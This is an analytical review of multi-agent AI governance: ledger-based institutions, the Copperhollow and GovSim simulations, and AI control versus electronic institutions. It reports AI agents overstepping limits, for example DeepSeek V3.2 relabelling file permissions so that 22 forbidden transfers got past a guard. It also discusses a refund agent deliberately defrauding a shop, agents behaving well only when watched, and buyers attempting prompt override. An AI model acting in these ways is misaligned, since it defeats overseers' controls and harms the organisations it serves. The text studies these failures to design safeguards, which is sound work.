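The companion paper's most ambitious proposal, reinforcement learning through institutional feedback, is to train models on the behaviour of agents that comply with an institution. Nobody has yet tested this in the Cournot market. Models trained this way would also learn from the detector's mistakes. For example, if the institution mainly rewarded diversification, a model could learn to make 30 units of each product and keep the price at 70.

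## Replacing the agents while keeping the institution fixed

The Cournot experiment changed the rules of a market and kept the firms' models the same. The opposite experiment, which keeps the rules and changes the agents, tests whether an institution's guarantees hold regardless of how its agents make decisions. The Barcelona researchers mostly built this claim into their software instead of measuring it. AMELI does all its checking outside the agents, so the claim seems to follow from the design. *Where Reliability Lives*, a preprint of August 2026 by Timothy Marsden, Matthew Collecutt and James Marsden, treats it as something an experiment could refute.

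A close precedent is a 1993 market experiment in which the economists Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders in a double auction with programs that bid at random. The market stayed almost as efficient, so much of its efficiency apparently came from the auction's rules rather than the traders' skill.

### A mining settlement with a ledger

The newer experiments take place in Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement whose software has three parts. The minds decide what the inhabitants try to do. The world holds the physical state, such as ore, water and the supports in the mine, and computes how it changes. The institution is a ledger that checks every attempted act against the state of the world. It adds admissible acts to a permanent record and rejects the others with a reason in a standard format, such as "already at destination". The three parts correspond roughly to the agent runtime,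 the environment and the governance layer. The researchers separated them before designing any of the experiments.

An inhabitant's beliefs do not affect what the ledger allows. An inhabitant whose own records show a load of ore at the mine may try to haul it away, but the ledger rejects the attempt if the load has already been delivered.

The researchers fixed five properties in advance:

1. There is a single accepted history, which no inhabitant can split or redefine.
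2. The ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a typed reason, meaning one that a program can read.
3. The ledger alone contains enough information to reconstruct every inhabitant's duties.
4. The ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice.
5. The ledger never accepts a claim to have completed a duty if the world's own record contradicts it.

None of these requires the inhabitants to be any good at their jobs. A settlement where nobody ever drew water could satisfy all five.

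The original agents, which the preprint calls native minds, are conventional programs with no language model. They store each belief with its source, but they ignore how reliable that source is when they choose an action. Their decision process also doesn't use the reason for a refusal.

### A tribunal that blamed the wrong people

In the first half of the programme, the researchers keep the minds the same and change how the institution handles evidence. Saboteurs cut the mine's supports at night, and the rock faces collapse days later. A tribunal, which is a fixed program, then looks for the cause. It may correctly identify sabotage, blame an innocent inhabitant or leave the collapse unexplained. The researchers score each verdict against the ledger's record of what happened.

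The tribunal considers eyewitnesses first, then tool marks on the rock, then weaker evidence such as poor maintenance. If people already believed a rock face was failing, its collapse is no surprise, and the examiner does not look closely for tool marks. Suppose a face is sound in the evening and a saboteur's work sets off an alarm by morning. If the record contains only the alarm, the face seems to have been failing all along, so the examiner misses the marks and the tribunal may blame someone innocent.

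One provenance rule corrects this by having each alarm keep the reading it replaced, so a sudden overnight change prompts a close examination. The table shows the verdicts on sabotaged faces with and without the rule.

| | Correct | Unexplained | False attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

The rule turned 40 false accusations into correct verdicts without changing the number of unexplained collapses, so the tribunal became more accurate but no more cautious. After the rule worked under one set of starting conditions, the researchers repeated the comparison under ten more. False attributions fell in five of them and did not change in the other five.

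The researchers then deleted the earlier reading from a growing share of the alarms. Losing a quarter of the readings had no effect, while losing half did as much damage as losing all of them. They attribute this sharp threshold to how they chose which readings to delete. More important for an operator, the tribunal issued as many verdicts as before and left the same number of collapses unexplained, but false attributions rose from 4 to 39 out of 102. The result of one routine check on the quality of its evidence even improved. The damage was visible only in the tribunal's internal count of sudden alarms, which fell from 35 to zero.

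Before building the tools for these tests, the researchers registered a prediction that worsening evidence would reduce decisiveness before it reduced accuracy. The test with deleted readings refuted this, because accuracy fell and decisiveness did not. A second test, which hid the inhabitants' beliefs from the tribunal, also refuted it, because the results improved. Correct verdicts rose from 70 to 75 out of 102 and false attributions fell from 4 to none, although the whole improvement came from one set of starting conditions.

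They had also suspected that the steady share of unexplained collapses, about 27%, reflected the examiners' skill and not the evidence, so they hid the tool marks as well. Without the marks, the tribunal left all 102 collapses unexplained when it had no access to beliefs. When it had full access, it left 42 unexplained and blamed innocent people for the other 60. In the terms of Bulling and colleagues, hiding the beliefs produced a monitor that was sound but detected nothing. This was partly due to the tribunal's design, because the hidden beliefs included the maintenance records that supplied it with innocent suspects.

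Beliefs were poor evidence here because nobody saw the saboteurs. When the researchers added a truthful eyewitness, a tribunal with access to beliefs named the right saboteur in 16 of 107 verdicts, up from none, and no verdict based on a witness named the wrong person. They had registered this prediction too, and it was correct.

The agents' intelligence stayed the same in all of these tests, so the changes in accuracy came from the institution. Han (2026) compares intelligence and institutions directly in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, using puzzles in which 16 clue cards together identify one of 12 answers. Small language models solved every puzzle when the rules distributed all the cards among them and required each model's transcription to be checked. They beat a much larger model, which had the same number of calls but no such rules, by 58 percentage points. When the rules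 left out many of the clues, the small models' accuracy fell to 26%, and a better reasoner could not have used the missing clues either. Han also found that institutions lose this advantage when nobody can check the reports, or when a stronger model can do the same work by itself.

### Minds disabled, restarted, replaced and misled

In the second half, the researchers keep the same ledger but replace the agents. Five agents have duties such as drawing water and hauling ore, and a run usually lasts a simulated week. The researchers made 114 runs, including comparison runs, with three in each condition.

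They began by disabling parts of the native minds. The most damaging change removed the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs. The average number of stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run. All five properties held, but no inhabitant attempted an invalid act in any of the 21 runs in this group, so these runs did not test whether the ledger would refuse one.

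Next, the researchers shut down minds mid-task and started new ones ten simulated minutes later. The new minds received their duties from the ledger, much as an agent in AMELI keeps its obligations when it changes rooms. They completed their first accepted act twenty minutes after the shutdown and repeated no work.

Another registered prediction failed in the same group of runs. The researchers expected the native minds to be careful with the speculation they generate in a simulated sleep phase. Instead, in each of three runs, a mind acted on a false hypothesis that a delivered load still needed hauling. The ledger rejected the attempt 813, 835 and 836 times in the three runs.

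The researchers then replaced every native mind with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose only memory was what the institution sent it. In a quiet week, the model's inhabitants completed between 321 and 429 accepted acts, against 16 to 18 for the native minds. This difference is a poor measure of ability, because the model acted whenever something happened, while the native minds followed a rota. All 2,581 of the model's reports of completing a duty were true. Neither kind of mind had any work accepted twice.

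One test involved equipment that someone else had reserved. The researchers had expected this test to be the most likely to reflect badly on their own design, and it did. The native minds tried to use the equipment 42, 41 and 39 times in the three runs, while the language model tried once, once and three times before stopping. The researchers could not establish whether it stopped because of the reason given for the refusal. In an earlier version of the test, the native minds completed more accepted acts with a vague failure signal than with a specific reason (24 against 16), which the researchers also cannot explain.

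Finally, they sent every native mind the same false message about a load of ore that never existed, and varied how much the minds trusted its source.

| Trust in the source | What the minds did with the message | Attempts traced to it, per run | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Stored it as a belief | 837 to 961 | 0 |
| No trust check | Stored it as a belief | 884 to 992 | 0 |
| Negative | Rejected it | 0 | 0 |

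The ledger rejected all 5,455 of the resulting attempts, which kept the falsehood out of the accepted history. It could not stop the inhabitants from wasting about 900 attempts a run on ore that did not exist. Only the minds' distrust of the source prevented that waste. In Copperhollow, then, the ledger keeps the record valid, but the amount of useful work depends heavily on the minds.

### Whether the guarantees could have failed

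The researchers designed the ledger to refuse invalid acts, so its refusals may seem unremarkable. They raise this objection themselves and reply that databases are also designed to stay consistent, but it is still worth testing whether they do under load. This is a good answer for the properties that the agents' behaviour actually tested.

| Property | What put it under strain |
|---|---|
| A single history | Minds with false or conflicting beliefs |
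| Typed refusals | Thousands of invalid attempts |
| Recoverable duties | Minds shut down in the middle of tasks |
| No duplicate work | Fresh minds with no memory of finished work |
| No false completions | Nothing, because every claim was true |

The 2,581 true claims are therefore evidence about the language model and not about the ledger, because a ledger that accepted every completion claim without checking would have produced the same result. The researchers acknowledge that the ledger never had to reject a claim. A scripted false claim, like the false message they scripted, would have tested the ledger.

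*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* avoids this ambiguity by counting attempts separately from violations. In its main test, an agent must not send a confidential file to another organisation without approval. With the written constitution, the agents never tried in 384 episodes. With the enforced guard, they tried in 51 of 384 episodes and the guard stopped them every time, so only the guard's result shows a working barrier. In 44 of those 51 episodes, the agent then finished the task lawfully.

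Another enforced guard in the same experiments failed because it checked a file's current permissions. An agent could loosen these with an ordinary step such as relabelling the file, although the original restriction still applied. In 96 episodes that allowed this, the guard let through 22 forbidden transfers. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of them, and its instructions did not mention looking for loopholes. The successful guard checked the original restriction and any genuine approvals, and let no forbidden transfers through. So a check outside the agent can still fail if it relies on a record that the agent can change. Copperhollow's ledger relies on a physical state that the inhabitants cannot rewrite, which is probably a large part of why it held.

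The second half of the Copperhollow programme also lacks a run with a weakened ledger. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) includes a control of this kind. It models an AI agent's actions, budget and obligations as a system with 273 reachable states and checks that five rules hold in all of them. It then deliberately breaks the model in five ways, and the checker catches all five. Switching off the Copperhollow ledger's check for duplicate work could have shown whether the scoring detects failures and how often the check was needed.

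A mathematical proof can cover more cases than any number of runs. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents a theorem that a system's declared rules hold whatever its agents propose, including deliberate attacks. But the paper warns that the system will enforce a badly specified rule just as strictly. A proof also applies to a model of the software, while the Copperhollow runs tested the software itself.

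Those runs are still limited evidence because they cover only one invented world and one replacement model. The researchers stopped a pilot with another model because its different speed changed the experiment. They report no significance tests. They also built the settlement, the minds and the scoring themselves, and have not released the software others would need to repeat the work. Their company, Taniwha, offers a cognitive engine for AI agents and guardrails for coding agents, so it has an interest in the results of both halves. In their favour, they published several results that make the minds they built look worse than an off-the-shelf language model.

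A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that no agent was trying to get around the ledger. The misled minds attempted the same impossible job hundreds of times. An agent looking for a weakness would vary its attempts or look for a way to affect the world outside the ledger. The experiments therefore did not test complete mediation, the assumption that agents can act only through the ledger.

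### GovSim, where survival depends on the agents

Replacing the agents had a very different effect in GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses for good. A run counts as a survival if the lake lasts twelve months.

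A full lake can supply 50 tons a month forever. If the agents take 60, the remaining 40 tons double to 80. If they take 60 again, the remaining 20 double to 40, and in the third month they can empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3% of runs, while most models never survived. When a greedy newcomer joined a community of GPT-4o agents, survival fell to 33.3%. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing runs on a smaller scale. They also found that large models could preserve the lake, while small ones failed unless the prompt reminded them what would happen if everyone overfished.

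These results are compatible with those from Copperhollow. GovSim does enforce some things, since no agent can catch fish that are not there, whichever model controls it. But it only scores survival and allows catches that empty the lake, so the outcome depends on the agents' restraint. A designer could make the institution guarantee survival by limiting each agent to a fifth of the sustainable catch, or 10 tons each when the lake is full. The stock could then never shrink, even if all five agents were greedy. The agents would still determine whether they caught enough to make a living.

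Rules can also influence results they do not guarantee. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the agents' identities, preferences and payoff instructions fixed, and found that changing the rules of interaction could still alter the collective outcome.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents in a version of GovSim make the rules. They write laws as short Python programs, the software tests each proposal, and a law that wins a majority vote is binding in later rounds. Rehm used eight newer models and counted a run as successful if it lasted all twelve rounds and no agent starved. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

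In the harshest version, lawmaking raised the success rate only from zero to 2.5%. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, so five agents need 35, but the shrinking lake eventually yields only 28, enough for four. The agents often proposed laws to remove a member and then voted those laws down. Rehm reran the vote on one such law with different ballots. Voters approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the preview named no one.

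The software could enforce any law that passed, but passing the law they needed was up to the agents. Giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start raised the success rate to 27.5%, and in ten of the eleven successful runs all five agents remained at the end. The money still reached hungry agents only if the community voted to share it.

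## Institutions and control-oriented oversight compared

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace the modular design of their Cournot experiment to two sources, electronic institutions and control-oriented oversight. For the latter they cite *AI Control* (2024), in which Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues look for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is deliberately working against the people who deployed it.

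The two traditions began with different problems. The Barcelona researchers wanted to run a market where programs belonging to strangers could trade. AI control researchers usually consider a developer that trained its own model, wrote the model's instructions and can read its logs, but still cannot be sure what goals it has learned.

### What they have in common

Electronic institutions and control-oriented oversight both treat the agent as a black box, but for different reasons. An auction house cannot look inside a buyer's program because the program belongs to someone else. A developer can examine its own model, but a safeguard that relied on the model's account of its intentions would fail if the model misrepresented them, which is the case the safeguard is meant to handle. Overseers may still read the reasoning a model writes as it works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*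 calls this one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, but warns that the written reasoning may not match the strategy the model follows.

Institutions and control systems also put their safeguards outside the agent, so both need complete mediation, meaning that every action the agent takes must pass through the safeguards. Both fail in the same way if an agent finds a channel or tool that the rules don't cover.

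Finally, both approaches separate detection from response, as the Cournot experiment does with its Oracle and Controller. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues link this division to robustness against adversaries. The division lets a designer replace a detector that agents have learned to fool and leave the penalties unchanged.

The designer still has to decide how sensitive the detector should be. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the Oracle to avoid false alarms, accepting that it would miss some collusion in the early rounds, because firms that fear false accusations may compete less. This is sensible when a miss means only a few more rounds of high prices. But if an agent could delete a company's backups, the damage from a single miss might be permanent, and an overseer would accept many false alarms to prevent it.

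### Where they part

| | Electronic institution | Control-oriented oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed agent | Willing to conform, or self-interested | Possibly trying to defeat the safeguards |
| Unit governed | Dealings among many parties | One AI system, with all its copies, and everything it can do |
| Who knows the rules | Every participant | The overseers, who may tell the agent the policy but not how they detect breaches |
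| Response to a breach | Reject the action, or warn, fine, suspend and later readmit the agent | Block the action, limit the damage, stop the system and investigate |
| Must the agent care about sanctions? | Yes, unless the rule is regimented | No |
| Evidence needed | Agents behave better under the rules than without them | The safeguards hold against an agent that is doing its best to beat them |

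Assumptions about agents have changed within the institutional tradition. Arcos and colleagues assumed that agents were willing to conform, at least to the extent of sending their messages through the institution. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that a designer can rely on agents to respond to payoffs, constraints and access rights, but not to have absorbed a norm. Designers of control measures also rely on constraints and access rights, but not on payoffs.

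The control side's best objection to institutions is that a fine deters only an agent that wants what the fine takes away and expects to be around to pay it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that dismissal and liability, which deter employees, do not apply to AI agents, whose identities are temporary. The deterrence condition in the Cournot paper assumes an agent that wants profit. If an agent wants something else and needs to break the rule only once to get it, there may be no fine large enough to deter it.

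A defender of institutions can reply that fines also influence owners, since a firm that keeps paying for its agent's breaches has good reason to repair or replace the agent, whatever the agent wants. The institution can also prevent irreversible actions and use fines only for harm it can remedy. I think this reply succeeds, but it concedes a lot to control researchers, because a barrier against a determined agent has to meet the standard they set.

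The two approaches also differ on whether to publish the rules. Published rules let honest agents plan and let penalised owners check whether a penalty was correct, but they also help other agents stay just inside the limits. A designer can compromise by publishing the rules and keeping only the detector's thresholds private, roughly as the notices in the Cournot experiment did.

The same experiment shows the difference in evidence. Under the institution, severe collusion remained in only 5 of the 90 runs. That result would please a competition authority, but someone testing a control measure would want to know what happened in those five runs and whether an agent could produce the same outcome at will.

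An agent might also behave well only while it believes someone is watching. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends tests that change what the agent is told about monitoring and keep everything else the same.

### A request for a refund

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. The agent can refund up to 100 euros per order and receives about 200 requests a day. Justified refunds usually total about 5,000 euros a day. A customer reports that an 80-euro lamp arrived broken.

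In an institution, the customer, the refund agent and the supervisor each have a role. The software rejects any refund for an order that does not exist or that the shop has already refunded, and any refund above 100 euros that the supervisor has not approved. A separate norm requires the agent to obtain a photograph of the damage. The agent can break this norm, so staff check ten refunds a day against the files. If they find that it refunded the lamp without a photograph, the agent gets a warning. After three warnings, its limit drops to 20 euros until it has gone a month without a violation, and the company that supplied it covers the shop's losses from a deposit.

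These rules suit an agent that is careless or too generous. An overseer worried about control considers the worse possibility that the agent is trying to give away as much money as it can, perhaps with the help of some customers. It could approve all 200 requests at 100 euros each and pay out 20,000 euros in a day. Every payment would be within its limit, and the staff's checks might reveal the fraud only after the money had gone.

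The overseer therefore also limits the daily total of refunds. Once they reach 6,000 euros, the rest wait for a person to review them. Customers send photographs directly to a separate checking program, because the agent's summary of them could be false. The agent cannot change its limits or the log. If the overseer finds clear evidence of fraud, the shop stops the agent and all its copies, since they can share the same flaw.

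The institution is designed to make bad refunds unprofitable for the agent's supplier, while the daily limit caps the loss whatever anyone's motives. The limit can also delay refunds to honest customers. If the shop has sold a faulty batch of lamps, refunds may reach the 6,000-euro limit by noon, and everyone who complains in the afternoon will have to wait.

The shop could avoid relying on the agent by having a person approve every refund, but at three minutes each, 200 requests a day would take ten hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers who face too many requests start to approve them by reflex. It recommends sending people only the risky cases and occasionally including a request known to be bad, to check whether reviewers catch it.

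### Checking each action before it takes effect

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests a design that falls between the two traditions. When an agent proposes an action, a layer of software outside the agent approves, revises or blocks it, or escalates it to someone with more authority. Only the resulting action takes effect, and a log records the decision.

The layer can apply rules that a filter on the agent's wording could not. For example, the wording of an offer to sell for 85 dollars doesn't show whether the offer is acceptable, because that depends on the seller's secret minimum price. The layer can check the offer only if its operator gives it that price. The paper's formal model explicitly includes constraints that the layer has no access to and therefore cannot enforce.

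Shi and colleagues tested the layer on an AI seller that negotiates with difficult buyers. The seller's lowest price was 90, the buyer's highest was 120, the opening price was 180, and they had ten rounds to agree. The researchers used a language model to create 50 buyer profiles of five types, based on transcripts of real bargaining in Chinese shops. Depending on their type, buyers made extremely low offers, tried to obtain the seller's private bank details, tried to override the seller's instructions, refused to explain what they wanted, or wasted time.

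With GPT-5.4 as the seller and no layer, 94% of the negotiations ended in agreement, but the seller took a forbidden action in 88% of them, and only 12% ended in agreement without any violation. With the layer, no forbidden action took effect and 96% ended in a valid agreement. These figures come from the GPT-5.4 runs alone, although the abstract attributes them to several models. With Gemini-3.1 and Qwen-3.5, 96% of the negotiations that used the layer also ended in agreement.

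A separate experiment used the same kind of buyers to find out which part of the layer mattered.

| Safeguard | Negotiations with a violation | Valid agreements | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Reminder of the policy in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| Check on the lowest price only | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| Monitor that can only allow or block | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
| The layer without automatic correction | 0% | 60% | 8.54 |
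| The full layer | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

The reminder did not help, much as the written prohibition had little effect on the LLM firms. Blocking alone stopped the violations but often left the two sides without a deal. The full layer avoided this by correcting the seller's offer. If the seller was about to accept 85, the layer changed the price to 90 and the negotiation continued. The paper calls this escalation, although the test involved no person or higher authority.

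Blocking alone had a similar drawback in a comparison with ToolGuard, a system that turns written policies into checks on an agent's actions. ToolGuard also prevented every violation but reached a valid agreement in only 60% of negotiations, against 100% for the layer. ToolGuard was allowed just one retry after a rejection in this test, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that it is inherently weaker.

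The layer's effect on the seller's earnings is less clear. The average reward fell from 26.95 to 18.39, which Shi and colleagues attribute partly to deals that the unprotected seller should never have made. The reward is the sale price minus the lowest acceptable price, less a small charge for each round, but the margin cannot fall below zero. A seller that accepts 50 for the goods therefore scores the same as one that accepts 90 in the same number of rounds. This makes the unprotected seller look better than it was, so the difference in average reward is not a reliable measure of how much the layer reduced earnings.

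The layer may let some violations through even though Shi and colleagues recorded none in 50 negotiations. If it failed in 6% of negotiations, they would have had about a one in twenty chance of seeing no violations in 50. They warn that indirect wording may get past the checks, and if they also used these checks to score the negotiations, they would have missed such violations. They also do not report results for each type of buyer, so the layer may handle low offers better than attempts to override the seller's instructions.

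For control-oriented oversight, the bigger gap is that only the buyers were adversarial. The seller was gullible but did not try to get around the layer. The buyers also did not try to exploit the correction itself. A buyer who worked out that the layer always moved bad offers to 90 would have learned the seller's secret price and could insist on it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it for later work.

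The layer also lacks many parts of an institution. It governs only the seller, so the buyer has no duties. It checks proposed actions one at a time and, in the tested version, does not track whether the seller later delivers what it promised. It has no standings or sanctions, and no way for an agent to regain trust. It would also approve each price set by two colluding sellers if the price was within that seller's limits, whereas the Oracle checks for patterns across firms.

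Checking an action beforehand is not enough if the situation can change during the action. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a similar layer for robots and name electronic institutions as an early form of it. Their layer checks an action before it starts, which they describe as regimentation, then watches the robot and tries to recover if something goes wrong.

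In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, robots without the layer always continued unsafely, while those with it did so in 22.2% of cases. Systems that checked actions only before they began were equally good at stopping unauthorised ones but detected none of the problems that arose later. The 22.2% failure rate may be a large improvement, but it would be far too high for a heavy robot working next to people.

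### When nobody controls every agent

Control-oriented oversight needs an overseer with authority over the agent and a reason to use it. Proponents of institutions can object that markets often lack both. No firm can inspect or switch off a competitor's agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also points out that collusion usually benefits the firms whose agents collude, while consumers bear the cost. A firm might monitor its pricing agent closely for theft but have little interest in finding out that it keeps prices high.

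An institution can address this by requiring its members to control their own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that shared agreements make such monitoring compulsory because successful collusion is profitable. The market's operator would also need data from the members to look for patterns across firms. The institution thus gives firms a motive to use control measures to detect collusion. Someone still has to check that the members are doing this, so the monitoring problem recurs with firms instead of agents.

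How far this can work depends on what rules the agents share. Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government distinguishes three settings.

In the simplest setting, one organisation governs every agent. It can read all the logs, change any agent's permissions and shut the whole system down, so control-oriented measures fit well. It still has to test the agents together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) studied this setting in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* and warned that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. For example, agents built on similar models may make the same mistake and then take their agreement as confirmation. Reid and colleagues focused on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones because they judged that unreliability caused most of the risk to organisations at the time.

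An organisation can leave this setting without noticing. If a customer of the online shop uses an AI agent to request the refund, the shop's system then includes an agent the shop does not govern.

In the next setting, several organisations agree on common rules and share some infrastructure, as in an online marketplace. Each governs its own agents but not the others'. If the shop's purchasing agent orders 1,000 lamps from a supplier by mistake, the shop cannot cancel the order alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that such agreements define important terms, set cancellation periods and name someone to settle disputes. Institutions commonly include these provisions, and control over the shop's own agent cannot replace them, although a limit on order size might have prevented the mistake.

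Larger agent markets would need further infrastructure. According to the summary by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls for markets designed so that safe behaviour is in the agents' interest. It also calls for permanent, unforgeable identities, unalterable records, and smart contracts, which are programs that hold a task's terms and verify that an agent has met them. The Cournot institution is a much smaller version, with a published manifest and a log but no smart contracts.

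Permanent identities would fix a serious weakness in any system of sanctions, which is that a dishonest agent suspended from a marketplace can return the next morning under a new name. They would also help with control, because investigators could link a harmful action to the organisation responsible. But a permanent identity and a perfect record of its actions do not stop an agent from causing harm the first time.

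In the third setting, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to distrust other agents by default and to contain and verify every interaction. Common rules can exist only if participants adopt them voluntarily.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a full set of institutions for this setting, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Parsons argued that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into the same four again, which gives sixteen kinds of institution, including investment, law-making, courts and education. A further division produces a checklist of 64 items.

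Ruan applied the checklist to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and the services around it. These include Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12% of which were active in the period studied. At most about twelve of the 64 items (19%) were present, though other ways of scoring gave 17% to 30%. Ruan found technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and nothing that connected the different institutions.

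Ruan also considers the objection that hostile agents will try to get around these institutions. Ruan replies that the scheme specifies what a society of agents needs and does not predict that agents will comply, so designers must build enforcement that can withstand adversaries. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest part to other fields, such as cryptography and incentive design.

The 19% figure measures how closely OpenClaw's surroundings match Parsons' theory, and Ruan offers no evidence that agents behave better where the score is higher. Ruan blames a lack of institutions for the leak of 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook and for the 1,184 malicious add-ons found for OpenClaw agents, but ordinary security measures might have prevented both.
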